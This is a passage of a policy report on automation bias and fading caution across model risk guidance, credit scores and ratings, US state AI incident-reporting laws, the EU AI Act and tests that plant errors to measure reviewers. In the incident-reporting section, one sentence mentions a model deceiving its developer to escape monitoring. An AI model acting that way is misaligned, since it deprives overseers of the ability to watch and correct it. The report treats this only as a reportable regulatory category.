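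Caution that lasts through a boom fits the lasting-lessons and built-in checks views better than the cycle of learning and forgetting. It probably lasts mostly because of rules, fees and minimums, since those apply to every lender that wants to sell its loans. To separate their effect from lenders' own caution, researchers would need to check whether banks investigate borrowers more thoroughly than they did in 2006 on loans that they intend to keep and that fall outside those rules.

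### Guidance on checking models

Regulators also tried to make banks check their models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It set out how banks should manage the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The guidance covers far more than credit scores, including models for pricing securities and estimating losses.

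Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means that informed people who can be objective about a model look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks should keep an inventory of their models and validate each in three ways:

- Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions.
- Staff monitor it in use, check that the data going in are still accurate, and compare its results with those of other models.
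- Staff compare its predictions with what actually happened.

The people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who built it or use it. Banks should review every model at least once a year. They should also track how often staff override a model, because frequent or successful overrides suggest the model needs revision.

The guidance addresses fading caution by describing validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also warns that a credit model can give a bank misleading results if nobody updates it after lending practices change, as Rajan and colleagues found.

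Public evidence on compliance is thin because bank examiners' findings are confidential. The best-documented case is JPMorgan Chase, which lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. That January, nine months after the guidance was issued, the trading unit had adopted a new risk model that roughly halved its reported risk. According to the bank's own investigation, staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank had a validation process, but its reviewers approved the model without challenging it effectively. As with the trading controls, a single failure can't show how many bad models reviewers caught at other banks.

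SR 11-7 lasted 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly with it on April 17, 2026, keeps many of the principles but softens the expectations:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
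| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigor matters more than how the bank organizes the work |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Failure to follow it | Not addressed explicitly | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

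The agencies attribute the revision to experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. A small bank with a few simple models may well have spent more on annual reviews than they were worth, so relaxing the expectation does not necessarily mean that caution has faded. But regulators relaxed it for every bank at once, including large ones whose models had changed a great deal since 2011. The fading-caution view also predicts this, though here the regulators became less strict, not the banks. Banks have their own reasons to keep validating models, and comparing how many they validate in 2025 and 2028 would be a useful test of whether they have become less cautious too.

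Regulators have started to fill the gap left by the exclusion of generative AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published in November, uses the government's new term for AI and covers lending decisions among other uses. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of the technology's sophistication. A simple program that can move money may deserve stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework gives examiners points to consider and does not require banks to test anything on a fixed schedule.

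Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the growing risks from AI, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks.

### Ratings after Congress removed them from the rules

Credit ratings failed more conspicuously than credit scores. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Many investors had bought those securities partly because federal rules treated a high rating as proof of safety. For example, banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and money market funds could buy only highly rated debt.

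Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Congress wanted investors to do their own analysis. Under the OCC's replacement standard, a bank that buys a bond has to determine for itself that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment. It may still consider ratings when doing so.

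Regulators were slow but largely did what Congress asked. Investors changed much less. The clearest sign came in July 2010, when another section of the same law made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The rating agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings for many securities backed by loans, so new sales stalled, and the SEC suspended the requirement within days.

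Baghai, Becker and Pitschner studied the written rules that bond funds set for their managers and found no decline in the use of ratings after the crisis. When the Federal Reserve set up emergency programs to buy corporate bonds in 2020, it also used ratings to decide which companies qualified.

Investors who no longer believe that AAA means safe may still need a standard that everyone recognizes. A pension fund that tells its manager to buy only "good" bonds will have trouble proving that the manager disobeyed, but a minimum rating is easy to check. Bhidé (2017) similarly argues that limiting the information lenders use makes loans easier to bundle and sell on a large scale. If so, markets rely on scores and ratings partly because they are standardized, an advantage that remains even when they prove inaccurate. Section 939A removed a legal reason to use ratings but did not provide an equally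 convenient substitute.

### When the score itself is wrong

From March 17 to April 6, 2022, a coding fault caused Equifax to miscalculate some of the inputs to credit scores, such as the number of recent credit inquiries, and it sent the resulting scores to lenders. Equifax later said that fewer than 300,000 people had a score that was off by 25 points or more, and that only a small number of them might have received a different credit decision. A woman in Florida sued, alleging that she was denied a car loan because her score was off by 130 points.

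A loan officer had little chance of noticing a wrong score because it looks like any other score. Mortgage lenders had some protection because they usually get scores from all three national credit bureaus and use the middle one. Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 640, 650 and 655. If Equifax mistakenly reports 575 instead of 655, the middle score falls only from 650 to 640, but a car lender that buys only the Equifax score gets one that is 80 points too low.

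Lenders kept buying scores from Equifax, which remains one of the three bureaus. This may have been reasonable, since the fault lasted three weeks and Equifax had fixed it before the public heard about it. Under the earlier distinction between acute and chronic failures, trust should have recovered. Cautious lenders could still have started watching for sudden shifts in the data they buy, as the 2011 guidance recommended, but no public figures show how many did. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over the faulty code and several other problems, mainly its handling of consumers' disputes.

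The Apple Card episode went differently, because the alleged error was not substantiated. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Others told similar stories, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, said it made decisions without knowing an applicant's sex.

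In March 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services reported that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit records generally got similar results, but spouses who share their money can have very different records, for instance if one has only used cards in the other's name. The department criticized the bank for poor customer service and for explaining its decisions badly.

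If Goldman Sachs had abandoned its model in 2019, it would have been reacting to an error that the regulator could not find. A few cases, good or bad, can't establish whether a model is fair. The regulator's finding is also limited, because a model can treat similar records alike even when those records reflect unequal opportunities to build credit.

### A new score in the same role

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only older versions of the FICO score from mortgage lenders. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, allowed lenders to choose VantageScore 4.0 instead. VantageScore (2025), owned by the three credit bureaus, says its model can score 33 million more people than traditional models can. In November 2025 Fannie Mae also dropped the minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting system, which weighs the credit data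 behind the score together with income, savings and other risk factors.

Fannie Mae removed the minimum score of 620 after almost 16 years. It now relies on another automated model, rather than human judgment, to make the assessment. That model may well be better than a single cutoff, but it is also more complicated, so an outsider will find it harder to notice if standards slip.

Competition between credit scores could revive the problem that Rajan and colleagues described. Suppose two scores are equally accurate, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a lender could pick the higher score for every borrower, the chosen score would be about 11 points too high on average. If the odds of default double with every 40-point drop in score, borrowers who appear to have a 9.1% chance of default would really have about a 10.8% chance. A model fitted to the old scores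 would then predict too few defaults, even though neither scoring formula had changed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could prevent this by requiring each lender to use the same score for all its loans, or by collecting both scores and comparing them with whether borrowers later repay.

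## What the record implies for rules on deploying AI

Sullivan & Cromwell, Knight Capital and Citigroup each had a policy, review or warning that should have prevented its embarrassing error. Another rule of the same kind would add little. A useful rule has to make people check a tool's output, or at least show how often they do.

### Reporting failures

Organizations can learn from one another's failures only if they hear about them. Three US states now require developers of the largest AI models to report serious failures, under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

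| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Few failures will be reportable. An incident generally has to involve a death, an injury or a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk. None of the failures in courts, hospitals, trading or lending described so far would count. Knight's loss of more than $460 million would have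 been too small even if an AI model had caused it.

Other organizations will also learn few details. New York exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year from 2028. California takes a similar approach, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Secrecy may make developers more candid, but a hospital manager can't tell from an anonymous total which procedure to change. Railroads learned from other railroads' accidents mainly through investigators' recommendations and new regulations. Organizations could learn from confidential reports the same way if state officials turned them into specific advice.

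Reporting everyday failures would be more useful to organizations that deploy AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor who also runs the company Wickard.ai, proposes that Congress require federal courts to publish totals of the sanctions they impose for misuse of AI. The courts already publish such figures for some sanctions in bankruptcy cases. Roberts argues that the AI totals could show whether larger penalties or judges' disclosure orders deter lawyers from misusing AI.

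The proposal would take little work, because clerks would only count decisions that judges had already made. But the totals would leave out cases that end in a warning. Like Charlotin's database, they also couldn't show whether people were checking less or using AI more, unless courts audited a random sample of briefs.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or identify people remotely by their faces. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware"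 that they may rely on it too much.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers, the organizations that use high-risk AI systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, leaves deployers free to organize that work as they like.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

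Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness will not do much to prevent automation bias. Competing tasks matter more for complacency, and the deployer controls those. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A duty to raise awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can confirm that a manual contains a warning but not that a tired employee remembers it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter complaining that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

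One paragraph of Article 14 sets a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

How much a second person helps depends on whether they check separately from the first, as the reviews at Pinsent Masons showed. If each person catches 70% of false matches, 9% get through when the two work independently and 30% when the second simply agrees with the first.

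Oversight takes staff time, and proving it happened takes more. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that small firms will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each high-risk system. A large bank already has staff for this, but a ten-person lender probably does not.

### Blocking unverified output

Better evidence supports checks that block unverified output. Alcohol interlocks sharply reduced re-arrests while they were installed. At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped more than half of a mistaken basket of trades, while warnings stopped none of it. Such checks help when caution fades, because they keep running.

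Courts could add a citation check to their electronic filing systems. Roberts mentions a "Hyperlink Rule" as a possible way to make lawyers check their citations. A filing system that rejected any brief with a citation not linked to the cited decision would stop most invented cases, because they have no decision to link to. Adding links takes little time, though courts would need an exception for decisions that are not online.

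A link does not prove that a quotation is accurate or that the brief describes the decision correctly. Software can search a decision for quoted words, but only a person or another AI model can judge whether a brief misstates what the court held. Liu and colleagues' best checker missed some misstated holdings, and about half of its flags were false alarms. A court that blocked every brief the checker flagged would turn away many accurate ones. It makes more sense to block errors that software can confirm by lookup and have a person review the rest.

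A checker built on a language model may also miss the same kinds of errors that the tool it checks tends to make. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors in the vendor's tests, and an AI tool then makes 100 errors. If half of them are misreadings that the checker is also prone to, and it catches only 20% of those and 80% of the rest, 50 errors get through instead of 20. A plain search of a legal database doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the case.

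### Independent audits

Audits are meant to expose rules that exist only on paper. California and New York rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as adding independent verification. From January 1, 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

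The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer complied with the law, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These are sensible protections, but the developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks it against, and a vague framework is easier to satisfy. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

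Even an accurate audit does little if nobody has to act on it, as Citigroup's experience showed. An audit law would do more if it set a deadline for fixing the serious problems an audit finds.

The Illinois audits also cover only developers. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' laws to serve as a national standard for companies that build advanced models. Those laws won't show whether a law firm or a hospital checks what the models produce. Extending annual audits to every user would be very expensive. Auditors would learn little by reading only policies, and more by testing the people who check the models' output.

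### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airports already test their staff this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. It also records every planted threat the screener misses. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens or inspected industrial products.

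The method addresses complacency by measuring how many threats screeners catch, and it may also help them catch more. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners never see one, and people are worse at noticing things that seldom appear. Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, so screeners see them more often.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared screeners' detection of these images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

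The data can also show when attention slips. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, describes a study of airport screeners with a heavy workload. Their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, at first by 2% and then faster.

A law firm could do the same with false citations. Suppose its partners believe that reviewers catch 90% of them, but the true rate may have slipped to 70%. Software adds false citations to drafts just before review, and the firm decides in advance how many misses will count as a failed test:

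| Planted errors | Misses that count as a failure | Chance that a team with a 90% catch rate fails | Chance that a team with a 70% catch rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 24% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 6% |

About 40 planted errors are enough to tell the two rates apart, if each catch is independent of the others. A firm that reviews 2,000 citations a month could reach that number in one month by planting errors in 2% of them. Ranking individual reviewers takes more planted errors, because their catch rates usually differ by less than 20 percentage points. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted threats per screener for a rough comparison, and at least 159 before it uses the scores to decide who needs retraining.

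These two teams may work under the same written policy, so reading it won't show how they differ. Sullivan & Cromwell's manual required lawyers to check every citation, but it couldn't show whether they did. A test with planted errors measures whether reviewers actually check. A firm that repeated the test every few months after a failure could also see whether its reviewers were becoming less careful, which surveys and court records have not been able to show.

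Planting threats is an imperfect test of screeners. They caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items in the covert tests, probably because some planted images look artificial or are too easy. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or learned to recognize the images. A law firm using this kind of test would need a steady supply of realistic errors, including false quotations and misstated holdings, and should not assume that reviewers who catch 90% of planted errors catch 90% of real ones.

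The firm must also remove every planted error before a brief reaches a judge, or it could make the same kind of mistake as Knight, which let test data into its live prices. A hospital should not send a busy ward alerts about imaginary patients, but it could run the test in a simulation, as the Leapfrog Group does with dangerous drug orders.

### Testing again when the model changes

Trust in one version of a tool can carry over to a new version that doesn't deserve it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations about five times as often as the older GPT-4o. A firm that had sensibly relaxed its checks with the older model would have needed to tighten them again.

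Existing law only partly covers this. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model. But each developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial, and the risk assessments in the report cover catastrophes, not whether the model invents cases. Under the European Union's amended AI Act, when a company takes over responsibility for a high-risk system by modifying it, the original provider must generally tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. That provision doesn't help an ordinary customer whose vendor replaces the underlying model.

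A better rule would require vendors to announce every change of model and deployers to rerun a fixed set of tasks before relying on the new one. The test can be small. Among 200 citations, GPT-4o's error rate would produce two or three false ones on average, and GPT-5.1's about 13. Suppose a firm tightened its checks after finding six or more. If errors were independent, it would tighten them needlessly about 4% of the time when the rate had stayed at GPT-4o's, and would miss a rise to GPT-5.1's rate about 1% of the time. Because errors cluster, a careful firm would test more than 200 citations. Checking 200 at $15 each would cost $3,000.

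A large firm can pay $3,000 for each new version, but a lawyer who works alone may not be able to. A bar association or law library could test each version's citations once and publish the results. Hospitals can't share results as easily, because the same sepsis model performs differently on different patients.

### When the tools get better

A rule that makes sense today may waste money when tools improve. In the break-even example, a $15 check pays for itself when 1% of outputs are wrong. If the tool improves until only 0.1% are wrong, the same check prevents an average of $4.75 in losses. A law that still required the firm to check every output would cost more than the errors it prevented, and staff would have a good reason to treat the check as a formality.

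Rarer errors are also harder to find, because people notice a smaller share of them and more of a checker's flags are false alarms. If a checker catches 83% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, one flag in seven is correct when 1% of citations are false, but only one in 61 is correct when 0.1% are false. Reviewers would soon dismiss the flags, as doctors dismiss sepsis alerts, even though the tool producing the citations had become more reliable.

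Rules can allow for this by basing the amount of checking on measured error rates and the harm an error could do. A firm whose tool has a good record on low-stakes work could check a random sample instead of everything, as long as it kept planting errors to test whether its reviewers were still paying attention. Giving each rule an expiry date would also help, by forcing someone to review it. The exchanges' price bands had an expiry date for their first six years, but Citigroup's loosened threshold did not.

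Small organizations need different arrangements. Half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's court cases were lawyers practicing alone, so exempting small firms would leave out many of the users who most need a check. But if 2% of citations were planted errors, a lawyer who reviews 100 citations a month would need 20 months to encounter 40 of them. Checks built into a court's filing system or the vendor's software suit these lawyers better, because the lawyers don't have to run their own testing program.

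### Stronger liability or required checks

Lawmakers could also make organizations pay more when a tool's error hurts someone, and let them decide how to prevent it. Rodriguez's proposals for tougher sanctions on lawyers are similar. A firm knows its own tools and staff better than a regulator does, and it can drop a check that is no longer worth doing. Liability would also put more of the loss on the organization that decides how much to check. Liberati and colleagues found that the right safety measure depends on the problem, which gives this approach some support.

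New York's RAISE Act does little to strengthen liability. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act, though they may still be able to sue under other laws. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations such as failing to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

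The same law leaves the choice of safety measures mostly to developers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about having them show publicly that they have considered the risks. New York has thus given developers much of the freedom that supporters of liability want them to have, while imposing little of the liability those supporters favor.

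Knight is the best example for people who want rules to prescribe the checks. It had far more to lose from a faulty router than from any fine, and it still left the gap open because its managers didn't know about it. Liability can't make a firm guard against a risk that nobody there has noticed. It also works badly when the firm is too small to pay damages, or when victims can't tell that a tool harmed them.

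How well liability works depends a lot on whether errors are discovered. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look for false citations in a brief, and the lawyer who signed it is easy to identify, so penalties have a reasonable chance of working. When a sepsis alert fails to appear or a credit score is slightly wrong, the patient or borrower may never find out. The case for regulation is stronger for these tools, but a regulator need not dictate how people check them. It could require organizations to measure how many of a tool's errors their staff catch, set a minimum they must meet, and let them choose how to meet it. EU aviation rules already do something similar by requiring more training for screeners whose scores on planted threats fall below a set level.
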